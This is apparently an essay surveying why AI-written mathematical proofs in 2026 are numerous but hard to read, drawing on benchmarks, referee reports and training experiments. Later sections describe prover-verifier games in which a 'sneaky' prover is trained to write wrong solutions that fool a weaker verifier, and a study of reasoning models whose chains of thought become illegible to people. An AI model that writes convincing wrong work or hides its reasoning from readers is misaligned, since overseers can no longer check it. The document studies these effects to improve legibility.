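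Orzel's other example is stronger. A problem posed by Paul Erdős had two natural starting points. Mathematicians were drawn to the one that involved clever tricks, but the AI system succeeded with the duller one. A reader of the post suggests that elegance is a useful guide when each attempt takes a person a long time, because elegant approaches tend to be quick to explore. It becomes less necessary as attempts take less time.

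This is a good reason not to let taste decide where to search, but readers can still reasonably want clear proofs. Srivastava found the Erdős proof more pleasing than the other AI proof because its steps had a sensible order, even though it began with the less attractive move.

Elegance and simplicity may be less closely linked than people assume. *As Thurston Says?* (Hanna and Larvor, 2020) describes research by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein on the adjectives mathematicians use for proofs. The adjectives formed four clusters, with those for beauty and those for intricacy in separate clusters.

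### Why experts keep more than one description

Thurston lists seven ways to think about the derivative in calculus, including as the slope of a curve, as a speed, and as the best straight-line approximation near a point. The formal definition is enough to derive the others, so someone who wanted the shortest description would keep only that. Thurston remembers learning each one as a new idea and working hard to reconcile it with the others. Experts evidently keep descriptions that are redundant in theory.

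Wilkenfeld partly answers this by pointing out that people can store information in both compressed and uncompressed forms, as most of us do with multiplication tables. But on Wilkenfeld's definition, the extra copies don't improve anyone's understanding unless they can generate something new. If time is limited, though, the redundant descriptions are worth the space they take up. A student who knows only the formal definition of a derivative could eventually work out that it gives the speed of a falling stone, but a student who already thinks of derivatives as speeds sees this at once.

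Compression with a limit on time captures much of what people mean by understanding a proof. It explains why someone who understands a proof doesn't need to memorize it, and why a few ideas can replace many separate facts. But it leaves out the purpose of each step and doesn't determine which questions are worth answering. Introducing norms wouldn't help a program that had to shorten only the theorem about sums of two squares, because the identity is already shorter. Norms would help only in a library with many other theorems that they also shorten, and even then readers would want to be told what norms are for.

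## What else could explain why AI produces more and explains less?

Even extremely good compression may not lead a system to write for human readers. Four other explanations concern how AI systems work and what people ask of them. The systems make a huge number of attempts, and they can write and reread long arguments with little effort. Their training may reward only correctness, and most of their proofs are unedited first drafts. Producing more and explaining less may have different causes, so an explanation could be right about only one of them.

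### Many attempts at many problems

In the summer of 2026, months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a team at Anthropic told Claude to "take a real stab" at it. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude soon turned to the related question of what share of the zeta function's zeros must lie on the critical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. It tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 subordinate agents vet its approaches. People did little more than tell it to keep going. The mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

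Persistence also helped with the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that OpenAI's model proved the conjecture after people told it not to give up.

The number of theorems a system proves depends on how many problems it tries as well as on its chance of solving each one. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems in the October release. A mathematician with the same success rate who spent a year on each problem would get one result about every eleven years. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) compares the release to three decades of progress in theoretical computer science, but also points out the low success rate. So an AI system can prove far more than any person without being more likely to solve a given problem.

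This explains the volume of output well, provided that checking attempts takes people little time. If a mathematician had to read every failed attempt, running thousands of them would be pointless. The explanation would be wrong if models proved nearly as many theorems when they could try only a few problems, or only one idea on each.

Search is a weaker explanation of why the proofs are hard to understand. If long, clumsy attempts succeed more often than compact ones, keeping only the successes will favor clumsy proofs. But most of the October results reportedly came from one prompt to one agent, so there was little opportunity to select among finished proofs of the same theorem. A search can also discard useful information, such as which of the 650 ideas failed and why, which might help a reader see why the successful argument has the form it does. Human authors usually leave their failures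 out of the paper too, but they can describe them if a colleague asks.

We could test this by comparing proofs that a model found on its first attempt with proofs of similar theorems that took hundreds of attempts. If the two groups are equally hard to follow, the amount of search doesn't explain the difficulty.

### Who pays for a long proof?

Piffer (2026) argues in *AI Isn’t Outthinking Mathematicians. It’s Out-Remembering Them* that AI's main advantage in mathematics may be memory. People can hold only a few unfamiliar items in mind at once. Experts cope by treating a familiar structure as a single object, which Piffer describes as compression. A language model can instead keep definitions, hundreds of equations and several abandoned approaches in its context window, the text it can process at one time, though it sometimes overlooks parts of that text.

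Piffer's evidence that memory limits mathematical ability comes from research on children. In one study, working memory at age five predicted numeracy six years later, even after the researchers accounted for IQ. This makes it plausible that people shorten arguments partly because their memory is limited, but it doesn't show that AI proofs are long because models don't need to shorten them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what else would have to be true. In the earlier example, a proof needs a 20-step argument five times, which takes 100 steps in full and 26 with a lemma. This time the details differ in each case, and finding a lemma that covers all five takes as much effort as writing 200 steps.

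Suppose a person's time costs a dollar for each step they read or write. Suppose also that a model writes steps and finds lemmas for a thousandth of what a person would cost, and rereads a step for a tenth of what it costs the model to write one.

| Costs we count | Five separate arguments | One general lemma |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the proof | $100 | $226 |
| A person writes the proof and rereads it twice | $300 | $278 |
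| A model writes the proof and rereads it twice | $0.12 | $0.23 |
| A model does this, and then one person reads the proof | $100.12 | $26.23 |

In general, the lemma is worth finding when

$$(L - \ell)\,(w + nr) > F$$

where L and ℓ are the lengths without and with the lemma, w is the cost of writing a step, r is the cost of reading one, n is the number of readings, and F is the cost of finding the lemma.

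The person in the table should look for the lemma only because of the rereading. The model shouldn't look for it, because rereading takes the model so little effort compared with finding a lemma. The model's thousandfold reduction in effort doesn't explain the difference, since it applies equally to writing and to finding lemmas. If rereading took the model as much effort as writing, the lemma would be worth finding for the model too.

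Having the model work more on clarity is worthwhile once the reader's time is counted, because an extra 11 cents of work would save one human reader $74 worth of time. The case for this work gets stronger as writing gets cheaper, but the model's developer has no financial reason to do it unless readers' time matters to the company.

The reader could also be another machine. In *The Power of Beauty and Elegance*, Balázs (2026) imagines a future in which AI systems that design medicines or gadgets pick what they need from a vast number of mostly useless theorems and don't need well-organized textbooks. With the toy numbers, the lemma would start to save work overall at the eighteenth machine reading, counting the author's own. So even fast agents would gain from shortening the results they use most, but they could leave the rest long.

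Real AI proofs fit this explanation only partly. It predicts that models leave repeated arguments in place, and Aryal found that OpenAI's agents do this more than people. But Aryal also found that the agents state more intermediate claims than people do, and that separate lemmas shorten their projects about as much as they shorten Mathlib. An author who could easily remember and write long proofs wouldn't need so many claims. The claims may instead help the agent find or check the proof. To test this explanation, developers could penalize a model for every step or give it a much smaller context window. If it succeeded as often and its proofs stayed just as long, the ease of writing and rereading wouldn't be the reason for their length.

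Formal proofs are long partly for reasons unrelated to who writes them. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a theorem about randomized algorithms whose proof on paper is essentially one formula. The formula only combines strings bit by bit and joins the results with "or", so any expert can see that a computer can evaluate it quickly once it has the strings. Proving this in Lean is very complicated. People who write Lean face the same difficulty, so it can't explain why their proofs are shorter than AI proofs, but it does make the length of any Lean proof a misleading guide to how long a paper proving the same theorem would be.

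### Training that rewards only correctness

If a reward depends only on whether Lean accepts a proof, clarity doesn't affect it, so a model that had learned human habits from human proofs might keep them. Training would make the proofs harder to read only if it favored something that happens to be hard to read.

Training a model to be correct could also make its proofs longer. Suppose a model can prove a claim either in one large step, which Lean accepts half the time, or in ten small steps, each of which Lean accepts 99% of the time. All ten steps would pass about 90% of the time (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90), so training would favor the longer proof even though length isn't rewarded. This could explain padded formal proofs. It doesn't explain why a write-up in ordinary prose would say too little about its most novel step, though a reward that ignores clarity wouldn't correct that.

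The natural test is to compare proofs from the same model before and after training on correctness. If the earlier proofs are just as long and confusing, the reward didn't cause the problem. There is some indirect evidence that a model can be better at proving theorems but worse at explaining the proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says that Claude may be worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems but is better at writing them up. We would expect this if clarity depends on what developers train for, but it is one expert's judgment about two models that presumably differ in many other ways.

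Rewards affect people similarly. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, writes that as computer science came to rely on metrics, researchers began writing more papers, often with just enough content for a conference to accept them. A group of theorists has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward and examine how thoroughly the candidate understands them. If committees adopt this and candidates start writing fewer, clearer papers, that would suggest the earlier incentives were partly to blame.

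Human authors also have reputations to protect. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a language model tends to fill gaps with plausible text partly because, unlike a colleague, it has no reputation to lose by being wrong. Lean has largely solved this problem for correctness, because its checker rejects proofs with gaps, even plausible ones. But a model faces no similar consequence for a correct proof that wastes a reader's time.

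Company incentives help explain the volume of output. AI companies invest in mathematics partly to show what their models can do, and it is much easier to announce that a model solved a problem than that it explained one well.

### First drafts without editors

Human proofs often start out messy too. In 1985, the computer scientist Michael Sipser asked Fortnow, then a new graduate student, to read an early manuscript of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a result about the limits of simple circuits. Computational Complexity recounts that Fortnow spent many hours decoding the notation until he felt he had checked every step. When Sipser then asked for the intuition, Fortnow "had nothing". He really understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof that built on one by Alexander Razborov.

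Mathematicians now say something very similar about AI proofs. Fortnow objects when complaints about OpenAI's papers assume that people wrote "crystal-clear proofs beforehand". Letovsky goes further and sees the complaint as an example of critics picking a new test of intelligence whenever a machine passes the old one. But a complaint about clarity can be correct even if the people making it are inconsistent.

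The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) provides an example of what editing can do for an AI proof. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of n switches and a list of conditions. Each condition gives positions for three of the switches and is met if at least one of the three is in its given position. The task is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the number of steps must grow exponentially with n for every algorithm, to at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero.

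On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI proofs that ETH is false. OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and a team spent ten days rewriting it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), which draws on a report in Science. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) attributes the description to Impagliazzo and reports plans for a working group to produce a proof that people can read in full. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared with the label "some parts" on a website that labels papers by how well people understand them.

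Two days after the release, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the best possible bound. Leaving out constants, OpenAI's algorithm takes about

$$2^{\,n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}}$$

steps, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction that multiplies n is 1 when n is 2^16, 1/2 when n is 2^256, and 1/16 when n is 2^65536. To refute ETH, the fraction only has to keep shrinking toward zero, however slowly. An author who cares only about the refutation can therefore accept a slower algorithm and leave out whatever made the original faster. Some of the difficulty of OpenAI's proof came from proving more than most readers needed.

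Other people soon explained the proof, simplified it further or reused it. Less than four weeks after the release, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a physics doctorate, roughly outlined the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*, drawing on a graduate-level text. On November 28, Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had a new proof of only 18 pages, which they call elementary and self-contained. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) applied techniques from the original proofs to interactive proofs, in which a prover must convince a checker that a count of solutions is right.

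Outside readers also supplied context. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its algorithm starts to do better than trying every combination. The version with the best bound does better only when a formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, so on any input that fits in a computer's memory, it is an exhaustive search. OpenAI's paper doesn't state this number, though it immediately says that the result is about theory and not faster software.

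This is good evidence that people can make an AI proof much clearer within weeks. AI can also help with the editing. Mazor and Pass say the main ideas are their own, but they used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions, formalize sketches and help with the writing.

But ETH was exceptionally famous, so it attracted editors that most results won't get. A team spending ten days on each of the 722 papers in the October release would need about twenty years. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, says that "somebody has to do" the work of finding useful results, connecting them and explaining them, and that mathematicians need time and recognition for it. Idrissi adds that five years earlier, new papers were already arriving faster than one person could absorb them. AI has made this shortage much worse, because authors can now skip the months of writing that used to limit their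 output.

A lack of editing probably can't explain the whole gap in clarity. Aryal's human research code was much better compressed than OpenAI's even without Mathlib's review, and Barlark reports that years of maintenance shorten human proofs by only a few percent. Both comparisons use Lean code, so the results could be different for unedited papers. A fair test would be to give mathematicians unedited drafts by people and by models, proving similar theorems, without saying which were which. If they found the human drafts much clearer, a lack of editing couldn't be the only cause.

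### Where compression is still needed

All four explanations are compatible with the weak version of the compression account, in which learning to compress text is one way for a model to become capable. Repeated attempts help only if the model has some chance of success, and training can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows at least occasionally. Pretraining on mathematical text is a plausible source of a reasonable chance of solving the problem. Search and low cost then make it possible to produce thousands of results.

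We need much less of the compression account to explain the form of the proofs. The cost explanation uses the account's arithmetic, because deciding whether to look for a lemma requires knowing how much it would save. But it assumes only that intelligent systems shorten a proof when that saves more effort than it takes, not that they try to find short descriptions. The reward explanation doesn't need compression at all, because a system of any design could learn to write tedious proofs if only correctness were rewarded. The editorial explanation doesn't need it either, because it would apply to any author who stopped after the first draft.

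These explanations do conflict with a stronger claim that people might draw from the compression account, that a sufficiently intelligent system will write well-compressed proofs without being asked. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence against that claim. Claude wrote most or all of a 17-million-line proof and then, within five days, helped produce one about 150 times shorter. People directed the rewriting, so we can't tell how much Claude could have done alone. But Anthropic's team got the shorter proof by giving Claude a different task, which suggests that the original was so long at least partly because nobody had asked for a short one.

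## Do more capable models write more clearly without being trained to?

Nobody has measured the clarity of successive models' proofs on one fixed scale, so we can't say whether clarity improves with capability. The best evidence from 2026 comes from expert referees. They found that some correct AI proofs were badly written, and that some of the readable ones contained errors that made them wrong. In one comparison, a model generally wrote better when people simply asked it for a proof than when it worked inside an elaborate program.

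### What "a separate ability" could mean

Someone who calls clear writing a separate ability might mean that models can't write clearly, that they can but usually don't, or that their writing improves more slowly than their problem-solving.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models can't write clearly. | Readers still find a proof unclear after someone asks the model for clarity and gives it time to revise. | The model produces a clear version on request. |
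| Models can write clearly but don't by default. | The same model explains the same proof much better when asked. | Asking makes little difference. |
| Clarity improves more slowly than problem-solving. | Newer models catch up with people at proving theorems sooner than at explaining them. | They catch up at both together. |

To test the claim about slow improvement, we have to compare models with people, because a count of solved problems and a clarity rating have no common unit. That claim could also be true alongside either of the others. None of this evidence would show where clarity comes from. The compression account predicts at most that clarity should improve even if nobody trains for it. To test that, we would need models whose developers had never rewarded clear writing.

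### The first round of First Proof

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published. In February 2026 they released ten problems and gave anyone a week to try them. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that in the organizers' own tests, language models produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two of the proofs were correct.

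Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, said the correct AI solutions had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". He may have meant that they relied on explicit calculation where a mathematician today would look for a more abstract idea. Srivastava's complaint about the AI answer to one problem would fit this reading. The AI proof had no organizing idea comparable to the human proof's. Orzel reports that the human proof begins by restating the problem in terms of a different kind of mathematical object, after which the remaining steps seem inevitable.

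Some of the February answers don't show how a model writes by default. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. According to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff sometimes asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts commented. They also had the model and ChatGPT exchange drafts to improve the formatting and style, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. The company evidently thought asking for clarity was worthwhile, but it published no before-and-after ratings, so we can't tell how much it helped.

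### What people changed in the unit distance proof

In May, OpenAI announced that another unreleased model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős showed that a carefully spaced grid does slightly better when n is large, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, far more than Erdős thought possible.

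The mathematicians Noga Alon and Arul Shankar judged an edited version of the model's argument. Alon called it "elegant and clever", and Shankar found it "quite well written up". Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then refined the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, no outside expert had seen the model's original output.

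Alon and colleagues then wrote their own version, which is a few pages long and assumes some algebraic number theory. They mainly simplified the mathematics. Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, where many numbers with the same norm give many pairs of points at the same distance. The AI proof replaces them with a series of larger number systems. It gets its unit distances from primes that split into factors in the larger system, as 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i) in the Gaussian integers.

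The AI proof used t different primes once each, which gives 2^t choices for each dimension of the system. If r measures how complicated the system is, 2^t had to exceed a certain power of r. But in the AI proof r grew along with t, so the proof also had to show that 2^t grew faster. After reading it, Will Sawin noticed that a single prime would do if it could be used up to k times. That gives k + 1 choices for each dimension, and the condition becomes

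$$k + 1 > \frac{18\,r^3}{\pi}$$

Now r stays fixed, and the author can choose a large enough k. In the paper's example, r is 510,510, so k has to be about 760 quadrillion, but this doesn't make the proof longer. The drawback is that δ is only about 6 × 10^−38. A separate refinement by Sawin raises δ to 0.014.

The new version also described related work that the AI paper hadn't properly credited. Victor Wang, one of its authors, thought its short length had helped people check it, because they might have been less willing to go through a longer argument in detail. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the mathematicians' work "paints a substantially richer picture than the original solution alone".

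The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* goes further and says people had to rewrite the proof to make it clear. Shankar's praise suggests this is too strong. But the rewriting does show that an author's choice of argument can make a proof harder to follow than necessary, which better sentences wouldn't fix.

This proof may also have been unusually easy to explain. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. An expert could also find a k-bit hint by trying all 2^k possibilities, so Gowers proposes a difficulty of roughly 2^k + t, where t is now the time needed to rebuild the proof from the hint. This is close to defining legibility as a code length for a reader with limited time. For the unit distance proof, one hint is to look for a counterexample. A later one, from Sawin, is to try larger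 and larger number systems while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full series would be fairly short. If so, we can learn little from this proof's good reception about how well a model would explain an argument with many surprising ideas.

### Correct proofs, good and bad writing

The most detailed evidence comes from First Proof's second round, in June. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 experts to referee the 39 solutions (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The referees didn't know which system had written which solution. Seventeen solutions passed, including five rated essentially flawless.

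The referees often complained, as Tao has, that solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed the hardest ones. But many of these solutions were wrong, and a model can't explain a hard step it hasn't proved. For example, referees found one rejected solution "generally lucid and readable" except for a vague paragraph where the crucial step should have been. The writing made this gap in the proof less obvious but didn't cause it. To judge how well a model explains what it has proved, we have to look at the correct solutions.

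Even the five flawless solutions varied in clarity. Referees praised the writing of two, both for the same topology problem, and said one of them was the closest to what "an actual mathematician" might write. They called a third "not well written" and said a fourth was hard to check line by line because its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated. The fifth used a new method to solve a problem about random processes and proved more along the way than the human solution did, but it left some notation undefined and gave no advance explanation of why its central lemma mattered.

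Three of the four systems relied mainly on the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro. One of the three also called several other models, so the other two make a cleaner comparison. OpenAI's entry gave GPT-5.5 Pro each problem with a short prompt. A UCLA team built a harness, a program that calls a model many times to work on a problem and check the results. Both systems passed the same five problems, but running all ten cost $4,799 with the harness and $117 with the direct prompt. The table summarizes what referees said about the writing on those five problems.

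| Problem | Direct prompt | UCLA harness |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | Best of the four systems, perhaps slightly better than typical human solutions | Sometimes so pedantic that it was hard to follow |
| Geometry | Slightly better written, with the same strategy | Inelegant, with little explanation of the calculations |
| Lattices | Not well written, with the concepts stripped out | Technical arguments interleaved and unmotivated |
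| Topology | One of the two best written | Far too long, and the least like a mathematician's |
| Combinatorics | Mostly well written, apart from citations | Roundabout in places, with trivial details |

The direct prompt produced better writing on four of the five problems. The sample of comments is small, and the referees weren't scoring the writing. But the underlying model was the same, so the difference probably came from how people used it. The direct prompt included instructions to organize the proof into careful lemmas and meet the standards of the mathematical literature, which may have helped. The result for the computability problem is also evidence that models can write clearly, at least on that kind of problem.

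None of the systems included a figure in the geometry or topology solutions, although referees expected figures in both. The direct prompt didn't ask for any, so we don't know whether the model could have drawn useful ones.

These solutions were better, but the AI proofs still took a lot of work to read. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

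### Unreadable reasoning, readable answers

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be much harder to read than the answer. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 reasoning models, using another language model to score how legible their reasoning was. Reinforcement learning often made the reasoning illegible, especially on harder questions, though Anthropic's models were an exception. The final answers stayed perfectly readable.

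It isn't clear whether the illegible text helped. When models had to answer using only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that they were using the illegible parts. But when Jose sampled many attempts at the same question, the less legible attempts were neither more nor less accurate. Some of the illegible text may therefore be a harmless by-product of training, and cutting passages out of a chain of reasoning could lower accuracy for other reasons.

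These models could evidently write both readable and unreadable text in the same session, which fits the claim that models can write clearly but don't always do so. However, a clear answer to a test question is much easier to write than a clear research paper, so the study doesn't show that the same models could explain a long proof.

### Praise for the ideas in the large releases

OpenAI's August and October releases are weaker evidence of how models write by default. People prepared the August manuscripts with the model's help, so complaints like Yuen's are about work by both. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the October proofs came with their prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone asked for clear explanations in the others.

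Specialists who praised the October results often praised the ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable". Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick from Sauer's own work in the "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from the study of long-run averages. A reader who already knows the trick has much less to learn from the write-up, so the same paper could be clear to Sauer and baffling to another mathematician.

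In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. But models have to submit their work in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether people can understand the solutions.

### Why there is no trend to report yet

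First Proof began to score exposition separately only in its third round, in October.

| Round | How experts judged the writing | Separate score for exposition |
|---|---|---|
| February | Informal discussion | No |
| June | Comments in referee reports | No |
| October | Scores and referee reports | Yes |

Tao notes that referees in June assessed both correctness and exposition. But under their instructions, a correct and comprehensible solution should need at most minor revisions, however bad its exposition. The June ratings therefore can't be used as a baseline for measuring progress in clarity.

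In October about 30 referees gave each solution separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems, and ProofCouncil, a harness that uses Astra and several other models, solved nine. By the organizers' count, each solved two more than in June.

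First Proof (2026) says exposition "remains generally weak", and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for it. Only one of its ten solutions was incorrect, so the system must have written some correct proofs badly. This fits the claim that clarity improves more slowly than problem-solving, but one round of scores can't show how fast either is improving.

Citations had improved since June, but only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate ones, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil's developers achieved this without retraining Astra, so at least some of the model's failures to credit earlier work can be corrected without retraining. This doesn't show whether its explanations can be improved the same way.

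Later rounds could make a comparison possible, but average scores may still mislead. Suppose an older model solves five easy problems, and readers give its explanations an average score of 0.4. A newer model solves the same five and five harder ones, and its explanations average 0.6 on the easy problems and 0 on the harder ones. The newer model's overall average is only 0.3, although it explains the easy problems more clearly. If scores do rise, that may be because developers trained their models to write more clearly, since OpenAI has promised better exposition.

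Researchers also need to separate clarity from other differences between proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compares AI proofs with the human ones in Thomas Heath's edition of Euclid, and distinguishes proofs that take a different route from those that differ only in how much detail they give. An AI judge first checked the proofs, and experts then overturned three of the errors it had reported. All three involved two propositions about square numbers. The judge had marked the AI proofs as incomplete because Heath's text also covers cubes, but they proved exactly what the propositions stated. A clarity score that treats the human version as the standard could be wrong for the same reason.

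## Can models be trained to write for human readers?

Training can keep a model's solutions clear, at least on simple problems. In a 2024 experiment, a model trained to write solutions that a weaker model would accept produced solutions that people could check more reliably. Developers have also built systems that make formal proofs several times shorter, though very short code can be harder to read. None of the experiments described here trained a model to explain research proofs to people.

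### Training against a weaker checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues took a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that had been trained on math solutions written by people, and trained it further on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct answers. The model got much better at the problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained versions, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

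This experiment compares the same model before and after training on correctness, which is the natural way to test whether rewarding correctness harms clarity. The reward does make short solutions to easy problems less clear. The result also fits the prediction that a model trained only on human mathematics will write in a way people can follow.

To keep the solutions clear, the team added a verifier, a model with about a thousandth of the computing power in its pretraining. The stronger model, called the prover, wrote solutions, and the verifier estimated whether they were correct. Each round of training had two stages:

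1. The team trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The team trained the prover to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did.

The prover's new solutions then became part of the verifier's training data for the next round, so old tricks stopped working.

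The size of the reward depended on how the verifier's score for a solution compared with its average score for the prover's attempts at the same problem. A helpful solution that scored 2 points above average earned 2 if it was correct and −2 if it was wrong. A sneaky solution with the same score earned 2 if it was wrong and −2 if it was correct. Any attempt that scored at or below average earned −1, even if it did what its role required.

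In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The original model gave the father's age, 45, after two short calculations. After five rounds, the helpful prover stated each step, repeated the relevant fact from the problem, and only then calculated. Its solution was easier to check but several times longer. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third, its arithmetic was right, but it had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three.

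In the main test with people, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgments. They became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as they judged the original model's, although the prover now solved substantially more problems. So the training preserved the model's original clarity but didn't clearly improve it.

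The verifier had to be weaker than the prover, but not too weak. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. When it had as much as the prover, it didn't get harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. Another possible reason is that a verifier that knows as much as the prover can accept solutions that people can't follow.

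### The price of clarity

The game improved accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% for the game and 80% for rewarding correct answers alone. The reward design may explain some of this gap. A correct solution that failed to convince the verifier earned −1, while a wrong one that scored half a point above average earned −0.5, so the prover was sometimes penalized less for a convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing correct one.

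The prover also had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the explanation to a separate model, and Kim and Lee tried this. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, even if it was wrong. On a set of grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained with a version of the original game.

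That comparison may make the original game look worse than it is, because Kim and Lee didn't let its prover reason before writing a solution. They also did no tests with people, so their result shows that a rewrite can preserve a model's accuracy, but not that people find the rewrite clearer.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes these games as mainly a training method, but also mentions Self-Proving Models, a project in which, after training, a fixed verifier written by people questions the model about each answer it gives.

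A simpler approach is to reward one visible feature of readable text. Some models mix languages in their reasoning, so in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek tested a reward for keeping to one language. Without the reward, a small model mixed languages more and more in its reasoning as training went on. The reward prevented this, and the model did about as well on mathematics and slightly worse on coding. *Think Natively* (2025) used a similar reward to train a multilingual model. Removing the reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English. These rewards solve a real problem for readers with little loss of accuracy, but a text in one language can still be hard to understand.

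### Training a model to shorten proofs

Developers who want shorter Lean proofs don't need to train a verifier, because Lean rejects any shortened version that no longer proves the theorem. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) used this check to train a model with 7 billion weights to shorten proofs written by systems trained only to be correct. One such system's proof of the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was 4,357 lines of Lean, with 16 times as many characters as the informal proof.

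Few examples of long proofs paired with shorter ones existed, so the team had the model make its own:

1. The team collected about 145,000 AI-written proofs.
2. The model wrote four simplified versions of each, and Lean checked them.
3. The team kept the shortest valid version. If it was at least 20% shorter than the original, the pair became a training example.
4. The team trained the model on these pairs and used the shortened proofs as the starting point for the next round.

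In another version, the model went through two of these rounds and then reinforcement learning. Its reward was the fraction of the proof's length that it removed, so it received 0.25 for shortening a 200-token proof to a valid one of 150 tokens. It received nothing if the new proof was invalid or longer than the original.

To shorten a new proof, the system generates many candidates, keeps the shortest valid one, and repeats the process on that one. After eight passes, proofs on the competition benchmark miniF2F were 88% shorter on average, and those on the harder PutnamBench were 57% shorter. Long proofs shrank less, so the total length of the PutnamBench proofs fell by 45%. The system also shortened four Olympiad proofs by 44% to 54% each.

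Shorter proofs were usually faster to check, but some were much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command to try every case. When Gu and colleagues had the system minimize checking effort instead of length, the slow proofs disappeared and the results were only slightly longer.

### Searching for the shortest proof

By late 2026, a general-purpose model could do this without special training. Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Par for the Proof*, describe their entry in a competition to rewrite 60 Lean proofs while spending at most $3 on AI models for each. The score for one proof was

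$$S = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{L_0 - L}{L_0} + \frac{H_0 - H}{H_0} + \frac{c}{k}\right)$$

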